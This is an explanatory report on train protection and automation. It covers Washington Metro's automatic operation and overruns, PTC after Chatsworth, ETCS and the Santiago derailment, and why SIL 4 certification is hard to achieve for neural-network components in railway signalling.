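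Manual driving might have prevented this collision, because an operator who had felt the train slide at Twinbrook could have braked much earlier for the next station. But drivers in Beijing were already controlling trains by hand in the snow when one train ran at over 90 km/h towards a stationary train, so operators who are allowed to take over also need to drive more slowly.

### Washington goes manual, then automatic again

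Metro stopped using automatic operation after the Fort Totten collision in 2009. For the next 15 years operators drove the trains, normally with ATP still active. Automatic operation returned to the Red Line in December 2024, to the Green and Yellow lines in May 2025 and to the rest of the system on 15 June 2025. This allows an unusually long comparison of manual and automatic driving on one railway.

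The Red Line's early results were poor on station overruns. Trains overran stations about 220 times between 15 December and early April, compared with 144 times on the whole system in all of 2023, according to WTOP's *A warning for Metro about expanding automated train service*. At that pace, the Red Line would have about 700 overruns a year. It makes up just over a quarter of the system, so its share of the 2023 overruns would be fewer than 40 if they were spread evenly. FOX 5's *Washington Metrorail Safety Commission raises concerns about automated trains, overruns* gave a lower pace of 350 a year, which doesn't fit its own count of 216 since December but would still be about nine times the Red Line's estimated 2023 share.

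Paul Smith, an engineer at the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), Metrorail's independent overseer, concluded that the automatic system "cannot be relied upon to make station stops at fixed locations". The commission opposed extending the system to other lines because it worried that this could lead to more than 1,000 overruns a year. It let automatic operation continue on the Red Line so that Metro could study the problem. FOX 5 reported that Metro objected to the criticism.

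Operators caused some of the overruns. They could press a button that cancelled the automatic station stop, and the train might then run past the platform, officials explained in WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025). That can't have been the whole explanation, because the cause was still not fully understood in June, according to Trains' *DC Metrorail still seeking cause of automated operation overruns* (2025). The commission had nevertheless approved automatic operation on the Green and Yellow lines by then, and it soon approved it on the remaining lines.

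An overrun is usually an inconvenience, but it can be much more serious, as at Shady Grove. According to WMSC's *ATO Inspection Red, Blue, Green and Yellow Line* (2025), inspectors saw a train overrun a station in May 2025 and gave it a hazard rating of 4D, the same severity category as an operator drinking from a container in the cab.

Metro has also learned from 1996. WMATA said in *Metro to launch Automatic Train Operation* (2025) that it does not use automatic mode in bad weather, when workers are on the track, or when trains in both directions share one track. The last rule also gives operators some regular manual practice. WMSC checked five trains during 39 minutes of single-track running in August 2025, and all had switched to manual as required, according to its *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection* (2025).

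### Red signals

Metro announced in June 2025 that no train in automatic mode had passed a red signal since December, but operators would have passed very few in that time too. Metro trains passed 11 red signals in 2025, only four of them outside rail yards, according to WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun Dulles Rail Yard* (2026). If a quarter of those four were on the Red Line, it would average one a year, or about half of one in six months, so zero was the most likely count even if automation had made no difference. The design is better evidence of safety than the count, because ATO cannot exceed the speed limit that ATP sets.

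The number of red-signal overruns has not clearly fallen since the change either. Metro had 14 in 2024, when operators drove nearly all the time, according to WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun at Brentwood Rail Yard* (2026). The commission's documents give either 11 or 12 for 2025, and there were nine in the first few months of 2026. Manual driving was the normal mode in yards even in 2004, so automatic operation on the main line could not be expected to prevent most of these overruns.

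There were six overruns in the first 98 days of 2026, against 12 in all of 2025. In April 2026 the commission called this increase of nearly 90% statistically significant. That claim is too strong, because if the true rate had stayed at 12 a year, chance alone would produce six or more overruns in 98 days about 11% of the time. Further overruns since then make a real increase more likely, but the published totals do not show how many trains were under manual control or had ATP switched off.

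On 20 February 2026, a train passed a red signal near West Falls Church while its automatic train protection (ATP) was off. One contributing factor was the operator's speed, which exceeded the 15 mph limit for running without ATP, according to WMSC's *Automatic Train Protection (ATP) Cut Out Inspection* (2026).

The commission then looked at how controllers had handled four other trains two days earlier. All four lost their speed commands at Capitol South station within about an hour, and controllers let the operators switch off ATP. Controllers followed procedure for the first train by ordering the passengers off, reserving the track ahead and setting a 15 mph limit. For the next three, the controller reserved the track but did not order the passengers off or set a speed limit. The commission rated these lapses 1B, apparently a far more severe category than the overrun's.

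Metro's rules did not help, because two of them conflict. One requires an absolute block, which reserves a section of track for a single train, whenever automatic train protection (ATP) is off. Another allows a weaker permissive block after someone has switched ATP off. A third sets a 15 mph limit unless the controller authorises a different speed. Staff have to apply these rules by radio, and in this case they had to do so late in the evening with trains waiting behind.

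In its annual report, WMSC (2026) found that Metro lacked a reliable radio system for operations or emergencies and did not have enough rail traffic controllers. These problems are less visible during normal automatic operation because trains need fewer spoken instructions, but Metro falls back on the radio and the controllers when something goes wrong.

### Accidents per hour of manual running

The accidents give good reason to distrust a fallback in which a controller's word replaces ATP. They don't show how much more dangerous it is than normal operation, because that also depends on how many hours trains spend in it. Suppose a network has one collision every ten years in normal operation and one every ten years in the fallback. With the same collision record, the fallback would be about 1,000 times as dangerous per hour if it took up 0.1% of operating time, but about 100 times as dangerous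 if it took up 1%.

Even with the hours, the comparison would be unfair to the staff, who take over when equipment has failed, snow is falling or trains are sharing a track. Automatic operation might do worse in those conditions, as it did at Shady Grove. A fair test would compare manual and automatic running in similar weather and traffic, with ATP active in both. Washington's figures mix manual trains that have full protection with others that have none, and Metro raised speeds on several stretches soon after automation returned.

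Accident reports also leave out successful takeovers. On two days in June 2026, inspectors found seven trains that had moved without speed commands, according to WMSC's *Rail Vehicle Operators Entering Stop and Proceed Mode Inspection* (2026). If those days were typical, there would be more than 1,200 such movements a year, and nearly all must end without a collision.

Metro could probably calculate its own hourly incident rates for automatic and manual operation. Its computers log an alarm when somebody switches off ATP, and its station records show whether each train arrived in automatic or manual mode, so it could combine these with its incident reports. This would be worth doing before the city goes ahead with the fully automatic Red Line described in *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (McMurray, 2026), because the person who takes over a train with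 no operator may first have to walk down the tunnel to reach it.

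## What mandatory train protection changed: Positive Train Control and ETCS

Many main-line railways long relied on drivers to notice a red signal or a lower speed limit and brake in time. After drivers' mistakes had killed dozens of people, governments began to require automatic train protection (ATP), which brakes the train if the driver doesn't. The United States finished installing its version, Positive Train Control (PTC), in 2020, but most of Europe's main network still lacks the European Train Control System (ETCS). It is hard to estimate how many accidents the two systems have prevented, because the accidents they target were already rare and railways were also becoming safer in other ways.

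### Chatsworth and the American mandate

On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train ran past a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and collided with a Union Pacific freight train. The crash killed 25 people, including the commuter train's engineer (driver), and injured about 102 passengers, according to the US rail regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration. The signal and brakes were working. The engineer had sent a text message 22 seconds before the crash, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Chatsworth Engineer Texting Within Seconds of Crash* (2008).

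The NTSB (2010) identified the engineer's texting as the probable cause and the lack of PTC as a contributing factor. Texting at the controls was already against the rules. A stricter ban would still have relied on the engineer to obey it, whereas automatic braking works even if the engineer is distracted.

Congress required PTC in the Rail Safety Improvement Act of 16 October 2008, less than five weeks after the collision. The NTSB had first recommended this kind of technology around 1970, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chair DeFazio Statement on Railroads Meeting Deadline for Full PTC Implementation* (2020).

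The mandate covers main lines with regular intercity or commuter passenger trains, and the largest freight railroads' busier main lines if they carry chemicals that are poisonous to inhale. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024) lists four kinds of accident that PTC must be able to prevent:

- collisions between trains
- derailments caused by excessive speed
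- trains entering an established work zone without permission
- trains running through a switch left in the wrong position

Congress set a deadline of 31 December 2018 and allowed extensions to the end of 2020 for railroads that had met certain milestones, according to METRO Magazine. On 29 December 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 required route miles.

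### How a braking curve works

To enforce a movement authority, the onboard computer must continuously calculate the highest speed from which the train can still stop in time. As on the Victoria line, the stopping distance is *v*² / 2*a*, where *v* is the train's speed and *a* its braking rate. A train travelling at 160 km/h (44.4 metres per second) and slowing by 0.7 metres per second every second needs about 1,410 metres to stop.

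The same formula gives √(2*ad*) as the highest safe speed at any distance *d* from the stopping point. Plotted against distance, these speeds form the braking curve.

| Distance to the stopping point | Highest speed from which the train can stop |
|---|---|
| 1,410 m | 160 km/h |
| 1,000 m | 135 km/h |
| 500 m | 95 km/h |
| 200 m | 60 km/h |
| 50 m | 30 km/h |

A braking curve sets a speed limit for every metre of track, so the system can detect a driver who starts to brake on time but too gently. For example, a train doing 110 km/h with 500 metres left to stop is going too fast, even if its driver has been braking for some time. On the Victoria line of 1968, by contrast, the permitted speed could change only from one block of track to the next.

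A real braking curve must allow more distance than this one. Each second before the brakes take hold adds 44 metres at 160 km/h, and a downhill slope of 1% adds about 230 metres to the stopping distance. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026) explains that PTC also accounts for the train's weight, the curvature of the track, and permanent and temporary speed limits. PTC warns the engineer before the train reaches the point where it must brake. If the engineer doesn't respond, PTC applies the brakes and can escalate to emergency braking. The engineer can't release the brakes until the train has stopped.

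PTC is an overlay, so it enforces instructions from the existing signals and dispatchers but doesn't replace them. If a faulty track circuit made an occupied line appear clear, as happened at Fort Totten, PTC would probably calculate the braking curve correctly but for the wrong stopping point.

ETCS also uses braking curves, but its levels differ in how they send instructions to the train. In level 1, the train picks up its movement authority from balises, which are transponders fixed between the rails. If the signal ahead clears just after the train has passed a balise, the onboard computer normally doesn't receive the update until the next one, so the train may have to keep slowing down unnecessarily. In level 2, a control centre sends movement authorities by radio and can extend them at any time. Level 2 can also work without lineside signals, but it depends more on central computers,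 such as the one whose restart lost the Cambrian line's speed restrictions. At both levels, the onboard computer supervises the train's speed continuously between messages.

### Santiago: a protected line with an unprotected curve

On 24 July 2013 a train derailed at 179 km/h on a curve with an 80 km/h limit near Santiago de Compostela in north-western Spain. The accident killed 80 people, according to the Railway Accidents Investigation Commission's *Final Report on Serious Railway Accident No 0054/2013* (2014), although the courts later counted 79. The commission, Spain's official investigator, blamed the driver's speed and named a phone call from the train manager as a contributory cause. The manager had called on the company's mobile phone to ask which track the train could use at a later station.

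Both the line and the train had ETCS equipment, but it gave no protection at the curve:

- **On the track:** the level 1 equipment ended about 4.2 km before the curve.
- **On the train:** the operator, Renfe, had been running these trains with ETCS switched off since June 2012.
- **In the fallback:** an older Spanish system, ASFA, allowed the train to run at up to 200 km/h. In testimony to Spain's parliament, the Congreso de los Diputados, a witness explained that ASFA checked a train's speed only near signals, and called this the main cause of the accident.

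The signals were green because the track ahead was clear, regardless of the speed limit on the curve. A sign for the lower limit stood about 45 metres past the start of the curve, too late to help. Drivers had to remember where to brake. This driver normally used a signal about 4 km earlier as his cue, but he was on the phone when he passed it.

Renfe had good reason to switch ETCS off, because the software on the train was incompatible with the track equipment, which came from another manufacturer. Trains leaving Ourense could miss the first group of balises and then run for a fifth of the line with neither ETCS nor ASFA. Going back to ASFA removed that danger, but this temporary fallback became the normal way to run the service. The manufacturer didn't deliver new software until November 2012, tests continued until April 2013, and engineers were still studying a remaining fault in March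 2014.

Investigators and drivers disagree about whether ETCS would have prevented the derailment. The commission concluded that it would not have, because the track equipment ended before the curve. It thought that having to press a button to acknowledge leaving the ETCS section might have drawn the driver's attention back to driving. That seems doubtful, because several times during the call he pressed the pedal meant to confirm that a driver is alert.

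According to Railway Technology, a 2015 study for the judicial investigation disagreed, finding that the lack of working ETCS on the train was a major contributing factor. A year later, it reports, the European Union's rail agency questioned the independence of the commission, whose team had included the safety directors of Renfe and of Adif, the company that manages the track. Bustos (2026), in *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?*, writes that most drivers know that active ETCS would have prevented the accident.

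Much of this disagreement comes from comparing the accident with different alternatives. Switching on the train's ETCS without changing the track equipment would probably have made little difference. ETCS that also covered the curve would very probably have prevented the derailment. A train braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1,740 metres to slow from 195 km/h to 80 km/h, so the system would have had to start braking roughly 32 seconds before the curve, while the driver was still on the phone. He moved the brake handle about 220 metres before the curve, and the brakes took another three seconds to act. Even emergency braking would have needed about 1,260 metres.

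The commission recommended placing ordinary ASFA balises before large speed reductions so that they could brake a train that was going too fast, a much simpler measure than extending ETCS. It also recommended that risk assessments for new lines cover a train's whole route, including the connections to older track. At Joo Koon in Singapore, trains also lost protection because of how old and new signalling worked together.

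The courts have dealt mainly with personal blame. In July 2024 a judge convicted both the driver and Andrés Cortabitarte, Adif's former head of operating safety (Railvolution, *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment*, 2024). In January 2026 an appeal court acquitted Cortabitarte but upheld the driver's sentence of two and a half years (Bustos, *Court clears Adif ex-safety chief in Angrois crash*, 2026).

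### Europe's slower rollout

The European Union Agency for Railways' *Third ERTMS Work Plan* (2026) reports that at the end of 2024, ETCS covered about 12,400 km of track routes, or 10% of the European Union's main transport network, and was installed on 8,730 vehicles, about 19% of the fleet. EU law requires ETCS on the core network, the most important lines, by 2030. Only 17% of the core network had it in 2024, and current plans would meet about half of the target, according to Railway PRO's *ERTMS deployment in EU Member States remains very slow*.

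ETCS protects a train only if both the train and the line have it, so either figure alone overstates its reach. If equipped vehicles ran at random across the network, only about 2% of all train running would have ETCS on both the train and the line (0.10 × 0.19). The real share must be higher, since operators mostly equip trains for the lines that need them. Trains without ETCS often have an older national system, but these systems can leave large gaps, as the Santiago derailment showed.

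### How often PTC is missing

American railroads report PTC problems to the regulator every quarter. According to the Federal Register's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024), they have to count initialisation failures, in which PTC doesn't start before a trip, cut-outs, in which the system is switched off, and malfunctions. They also have to identify which part of the system was responsible.

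In 2023 PTC failed to initialise on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains, according to the Federal Railroad Administration, or about three trains a day on a network of nearly 59,000 route miles. The count excludes failures that began in onboard equipment, because the regulator was looking for faults that could affect many trains at once. Voluntary reports also told the regulator of eight outages that had prevented PTC from initialising on several trains, but there may have been more that weren't reported.

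Onboard hardware failures may be the biggest cause of lost PTC protection. Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study*, analysed help-desk records from four railroads, collected in a project that ran from 2018 to 2021. They calculated that if onboard hardware ran 2.5 times as long between failures, trains would spend 45% less time without PTC protection. That improvement would prevent 60% of onboard hardware failures. If repair times stayed the same, onboard hardware failures must therefore have caused about three-quarters of the unprotected time (0.45 / 0.60).

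Mistakes by people using PTC caused the most disruption and accounted for about 30% of the delay. These are rough estimates, because many records didn't identify a cause and the railroads classified problems differently. Onboard equipment was becoming more reliable during the study, so its share may be smaller now.

A train whose PTC fails to start generally may not leave, but one that loses PTC on the way may continue under restrictions. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration proposed letting trains run at reduced speeds for the first 24 hours of an outage that affects several of them. After that, they would have to be able to stop within half the distance the crew can see, and could not exceed 20 mph. Railroads supported the proposal because the existing rule could strand passengers. Unions worried that the proposal might delay repairs.

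The regulator also reported no accidents associated with the temporary shutdowns it had approved for maintenance and construction from 2022 to early 2024. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because the regulator estimates that such shutdowns affect about 5,200 train movements a year, or a little over 10,000 in two years. Zero accidents in 10,000 movements is compatible with a true rate of one in about 3,300, which would be alarmingly high for a railway.

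### Crashes that PTC was not built to stop

Some collisions happen within the limits that PTC enforces. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (September 2026) described seven collisions since February 2024 in which crews appeared to have broken the restricted-speed rules. These rules apply, for example, when a train enters a section of track that another train may already occupy. The crew must be able to stop within half the distance they can see, so if a bend hides everything beyond 20 car lengths, they must be able to stop within 10.

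In this situation, PTC typically enforces only the upper limit of 20 mph. It doesn't detect a stationary train or account for how far the crew can see. Five of the seven trains were travelling at 20 mph or less when they collided, so PTC could have been working normally. The other two were doing 27 and 30 mph, and the advisory doesn't state whether PTC was active on them.

The regulator's preliminary investigations suggest that some crews treat the enforced limit as a safe speed. If so, PTC has introduced a new kind of mistake while preventing older ones. The advisory doesn't compare the number of these collisions before and after PTC, so it doesn't show whether they have become more common.

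Speed supervision also can't prevent an accident caused by a broken rail when the train is allowed to run at full speed. Euronews (2026) reported that Spanish police attributed the January 2026 accident in Andalusia, which killed 46 people, to a broken rail and ruled out negligence by the drivers. The evening before, the signalling equipment had registered an electrical change consistent with a break, but it wasn't set to raise an alarm because such readings were considered unreliable. As with Washington's 8,000 weekly alarms, having the data did not prevent the accident, though an alarm that is usually false may be little better than none.

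### Did mandatory protection reduce accidents?

PTC can explain only part of the improvement in American railway safety. The Mineta Transportation Institute reports that train accidents per million train-miles have fallen by 31% since 2005 and by 13% since 2023, which implies a fall of about 21% between 2005 and 2023. The 13% fall came more than two years after PTC was running on every required line, so PTC's introduction is unlikely to explain it.

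Accidents that PTC doesn't target have fallen too. In 2025 derailments, equipment-caused accidents and track-caused accidents each reached record lows, according to the Association of American Railroads' *FRA Data Confirm Freight Rail Achieved Record Safety Performance in 2025*. The association represents the railroads and has an interest in reporting good results, but its figures come from federal data. Since PTC can't fix defects in track or equipment, maintenance, monitoring or other changes must have contributed.

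The accidents that PTC does target are too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison. If the lines that now have it used to average one fatal collision like Chatsworth every three years, there would be about a 14% chance of going six years without another even if PTC had no effect.

Counting past accidents that PTC could have prevented avoids this problem but assumes that the system would have been installed, switched on and working. An analyst who knew only that the Santiago line and train had ETCS might have concluded that the system already prevented speeding there. Railroads also report how often PTC braked a train when it is "reasonable to assume" that the braking prevented an accident. Some of the trains' engineers would have braked a few seconds later anyway, so the count probably overstates the benefit.

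The best evidence for train protection is therefore its mechanism, because engineers can calculate a braking curve and test it against a real train. The Santiago investigators confirmed that the train's brakes had performed as its approval tests predicted. A learned system that decided when to brake would not have such a simple formula to check.

A better statistical study of PTC is still possible. Railroads introduced it over several years, so researchers could compare lines that already had it with similar lines that did not yet have it, as the Federal Highway Administration did with Florida's adaptive signals. They would need to count only the four kinds of accident that PTC targets and adjust for the priority railroads gave to higher-risk lines. Red signals passed without permission would also be a useful measure because they are far more common than collisions.

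## SIL 4 certification and the obstacle it poses to learned components

The braking curve that PTC and ETCS enforce is a short formula, but a computer has to apply it correctly every second for decades. Before a European railway puts such a computer into service, the supplier must convince an assessor that it will very rarely fail dangerously. SIL 4, the level for the most critical functions, requires less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Nobody can demonstrate such a rate by testing alone, whether for hand-written software or a neural network. Suppliers of hand-written software add evidence about how people specified, built and checked it, but much of that evidence doesn't exist for a neural network.

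### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

The relevant requirements are in three standards from CENELEC, Europe's committee for electrotechnical standards. EN 50126 covers the whole life of a railway system, and its second part gives methods for deriving safety requirements, according to Norway's standards committee, NEK (2017). EN 50129, published in the Netherlands as NEN's *Railway applications* (2018), covers electronic signalling systems and their hardware. EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), covers software. It replaced EN 50128, and national bodies had to withdraw conflicting standards by 30 October 2026.

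Certification under these standards goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers list the hazards, such as a train receiving permission to enter occupied track, and estimate the consequences.
2. The railway sets a tolerable hazard rate for each one, which is the highest frequency it will accept.
3. Engineers share out that rate among the functions that could cause the hazard. Each function's share determines its safety integrity level (SIL).
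4. The supplier follows the development methods for that level and calculates whether the hardware meets its target.
5. The supplier sets out the evidence in a document known as a safety case, and an independent assessor judges it.

Suppose a railway tolerates one false permission per 100 million hours, and either train detection or the calculation of movement authorities could cause one. If engineers split that rate equally, each function is allowed at most five dangerous failures per billion hours. Both functions then need SIL 4, the highest level, which covers tolerable rates of at least one but fewer than ten dangerous failures per billion hours.

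Such low rates are reasonable given the number of units in service. If 10,000 units each fail dangerously once in a billion hours on average, one of them will do so about every 11 years.

Hardware and software reach a safety integrity level in different ways. Engineers can estimate how often a hardware component will break. Software doesn't wear out, but it fails when a situation exposes a mistake in its design. Under EN 50129, it is "not feasible to quantify systematic failures" of this kind, so the standard prescribes methods for avoiding them. A supplier that has followed the methods doesn't have to include these failures when it calculates whether a function meets its target. A SIL 4 label on software is therefore a judgement about the work behind it, not a measured failure rate. A supplier must have followed the methods to earn the label, even if its software has a good failure rate.

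### Three billion hours without a failure

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−λ*n*). This chance falls to 5% when λ*n* is about 3, so after *n* hours without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* per hour. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous failures is below one in a billion per hour, the system must run for about 3 billion hours without one.

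| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Position in the SIL bands | Failure-free hours | Time with one unit | Time with 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Upper limit of SIL 1 | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | Upper limit of SIL 2 | 3 million | 342 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million | Upper limit of SIL 3 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 125 days |
| 1 in 100 million | Upper limit of SIL 4 | 300 million | 34,000 years | 3.4 years |
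| 1 in 1 billion | Lower limit of SIL 4 | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

The last column shows an optimistic case, in which all 10,000 units run the same software around the clock in similar conditions and somebody notices every dangerous failure. Thales, by contrast, tailored its signalling software to each metro. A single dangerous failure also raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. Once engineers fix the fault, they have a different program, and the fix may have introduced a new fault.

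Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA about programs written by people, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined whether engineers could shorten the testing by removing bugs one by one and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, the trend suggested that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the software was reliable enough for a flight-control system, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

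Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how much confidence a successful test justifies. If someone starts with no knowledge of the software and it runs for *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one in two, but the chance of another billion is about one in a million. Any greater confidence must rest on grounds other than the test.

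IEC 61508 is the general standard behind the railway standards. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 even though it recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

Faster computers solve only part of the problem. If 10,000 simulators each ran 100 times faster than real time, they would cover 3 billion hours in about four months, but the result would apply only to the simulated railway. A simulator of the Washington Metro would probably have left out the stray pulses that hid a train at Fort Totten, because the engineers building it wouldn't have known about them.

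### What written software offers instead

Under EN 50716, engineers break a system's requirements down into smaller ones, and then into components and code. At SIL 3 and 4, they must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A reviewer can also trace backwards from the code and tests, and may find code that serves no requirement or a requirement that nobody implemented. Tracing doesn't catch a requirement that people forgot to write down, as happened with the conflict zones in Hong Kong's signalling software.

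The table shows how the standard rates several methods, and why each is difficult to apply to a neural network.

| Method | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 | Difficulty with a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Highly recommended | Mandatory | No requirement leads to a particular number in the network |
| Modular design | Mandatory | Mandatory | Training usually adjusts the whole network together |
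| Static analysis (checking code without running it) | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | The code doesn't reveal what the network has learned |
| Measuring how much code the tests have run | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | One test can run nearly all the code |
| Formal proof | Recommended | Highly recommended | Practical mainly for small networks with precisely defined inputs |

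In ordinary software, a rule for an unusual situation has its own lines of code, so engineers can check whether any test has run it. A neural network's program mostly multiplies and adds, and it runs the same lines for a clear track as for an obstacle in fog. A test on a clear track can therefore run every line without revealing anything about how the network behaves in fog.

The standard can cover parts of a learned component. According to CENELEC's guidance, the program that trains the network and the platform that runs it are both ordinary software, which engineers can develop to a given SIL. Engineers still lack the evidence needed to certify the trained network itself.

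EN 50716 lets suppliers configure a general program with data, such as the gradients and speed limits in a train's onboard map, provided they test the result. At SIL 3 and 4, they must also work through checklists. An engineer can compare a speed limit in the map with the railway's records for that stretch of track. A supplier might argue that a network's numbers are data too, but there are no such records to compare them with.

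Learned components are also harder to modify. After a modification at SIL 3 or 4, engineers must analyse what else it could affect, and they may be able to limit the new tests to those parts. They probably cannot limit the tests this way after retraining a network.

Using a good development method gives only limited evidence that a product will meet its target. Littlewood and Strigini considered a method that had succeeded in all *n* of its previous projects. Someone with no other information should put the chance of success on the next project at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next product would still have a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target. Proofs can contain mistakes, and even a correct proof applies only to a description of the railway, which may be incomplete.

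An assessor has more evidence to examine for written SIL 4 software than for a neural network, because written software has requirements, code and perhaps proofs as well as test results. For a network, there is little besides the tests and the training data. Advocates of learned control can still fairly object that nobody has measured the failure rate of written SIL 4 software in advance either, which weakens any claim that such software is known to meet the SIL 4 failure-rate target.

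### What the standards permit

EN 50716 rates "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" as "not recommended" in safety software from SIL 1 to SIL 4, but allows suppliers to use it if they document their reasons. If a supplier uses one of the standard's approved combinations of methods, the assessor must accept the choice and can check only whether the supplier applied them correctly. For any other combination, the supplier must justify the choice, and the assessor may still reject it. A supplier of a learned protection system would therefore take on a large commercial risk.

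The standard makes no recommendation for or against machine learning at Basic Integrity, the level below SIL 1. Automatic train operation (ATO) and timetabling may need no more than this level if the hazard analysis shows that other equipment prevents their errors from becoming dangerous. A learned component could then qualify much more easily.

CENELEC's guidance also names four problems that it doesn't expect current techniques, or those in development, to solve with confidence:

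- making sure that the training data are accurate and leave out no situation likely to occur
- verifying a trained network whose structure nobody can analyse
- checking that the network has learned the intended function and not merely something close to it
- dealing with small changes to an input, such as an image, that completely change the network's answer

The guidance dates from 2023, but CENELEC has not relaxed the rating since. In May 2026 it published a new edition of EN 50129, *Railway Application* (2026), whose main changes concern matters such as qualification tests, cybersecurity and electrical insulation, not AI. The 2018 edition can remain in use until 31 May 2029.

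An amendment to EN 50716 deals with AI, but it is meant to clarify the existing rules without changing their technical requirements. One reason, according to the proposal published by the British standards body BSI, *NWIP EN 50716:2023/prA1 Railway Applications*, is that AI standards for safety-critical fields such as rail are still at an early stage. The draft, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), went out for comment in April 2026, and publication is due in April 2027.

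One planned clarification is that the "not recommended" rating mainly concerns the design of safety software and doesn't strictly apply to support tools. For example, an engineer might use AI to help write or test an interlocking program. The program would still be ordinary code that people could review, trace and perhaps prove correct, so this use avoids most of the obstacles a learned controller faces.

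### A certified monitor around an uncertified component

Since neural networks are so hard to certify, an obvious alternative is to certify a simpler component that stops the network from doing harm. EN 50129 already accepts a design in which one unit performs a safety function and an independent unit quickly detects the first unit's dangerous faults and forces a safe state. EN 50716 recommends a related software technique, the "safety bag", at every SIL. The division between ATO and automatic train protection (ATP) and the conflict monitor at a road junction follow the same idea.

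A monitor works well when it can detect danger without relying on the network. ATP has the train's speed and the end of its movement authority, so it can override a learned driving program using only the braking formula. A monitor for obstacle detection, however, would itself have to detect a person on the track whom the network had missed, and engineers used a network because they couldn't write a reliable rule for that.

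Replacing the component behind a monitor can also change the overall risk, even if the monitor stays the same. Suppose the monitor misses one dangerous request in a million. If the old controller makes such a request once in 10,000 hours, one gets through every 10 billion hours. If a learned controller makes one every 100 hours, one gets through every 100 million hours. Anyone who installs a learned optimiser should therefore record how often the monitor intervenes.

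The calculation is more favourable for a monitor so simple that it may contain no design faults. Suppose a learned component does something dangerous once in 10,000 hours, and assessors are 99.99% sure that the monitor's design is perfect. Even if a flawed monitor would miss every danger, multiplying the two figures gives an average of one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, the edge of SIL 4. The network needs only modest reliability, which testing can establish. But the safety case then depends almost entirely on the 99.99% confidence in the monitor, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted in 1993 that anyone could justify such confidence for more than a very small program.

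### Redundancy

Railways have long combined unreliable components into reliable systems. EN 50129 gives the example of two identical units that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If each fault is detected and dealt with within an hour, both units will be faulty together about twice in 100 million hours. By the same calculation, if a fault goes unnoticed for 100 hours, the rate rises to about twice in a million hours.

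The formula assumes that the units fail independently, which is often reasonable for broken components but not for mistakes in software. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million test inputs. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so people who work separately still tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

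Two networks that learned from the same pictures would probably share many weaknesses. A network that uses a camera and another that uses radar should share fewer, but engineers would still have to show how rarely both fail together. Butler and Finelli calculate that if two programs fail together once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure. The testers might then conclude that the programs were independent and overstate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

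### Statistics for a narrower task

A supplier could restrict a learned component to an operational design domain, a written description of the conditions it may work in, such as a fenced line in daylight at no more than 40 km/h. This restriction makes it easier to run tests that represent real operation. It doesn't reduce the hours of testing required, because under the 3/*n* bound those hours depend only on the failure rate the supplier wants to show.

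Requiring less of the component helps more. If fences, low speeds and other equipment provide most of the risk reduction, the learned part might need only SIL 1. One hundred trains that each ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure would then provide the 300,000 hours in the table. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though measuring it is unlikely to be practical in every case. Ashmore also argues that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

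The statistical objection largely disappears at SIL 1, but the "not recommended" rating remains and looks harder to defend than at SIL 4. CENELEC might answer that 300,000 failure-free hours give little assurance about a rare situation missing from both the training data and the tests.

### Proving things about small networks

Formal proof is possible for some neural networks. Many consist of units that either output zero or pass on a weighted sum of their inputs. Once the set of units that output zero is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations that a computer can check. A network with 50 such units has up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of zero and nonzero units, or about a thousand trillion, but a good solver can rule out huge groups of them at once.

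This could suit a small network that receives a train's speed and its distance from a stopping point. Engineers could require the network to brake whenever the distance is shorter than the braking curve allows, and check that it does so for every possible pair of values. But they could also use a rule that precise directly as a monitor, so the proof adds little protection.

Cameras pose a more basic problem, because an image contains millions of numbers and nobody has a formula that separates all the images with a person on the track from all those without. A proof might show that a network's answer stays the same when each pixel changes slightly, which addresses the last of CENELEC's four problems, but it wouldn't show that the answer was right.

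### The safe.trAIn safety case

The German project safe.trAIn tried to build a safety argument for AI that detects obstacles from a driverless regional train. In slides from February 2025, the project reported that rail had no safety standard for AI-based perception, unclear requirements for assessing it and no established tools (safe.trAIn, 2025).

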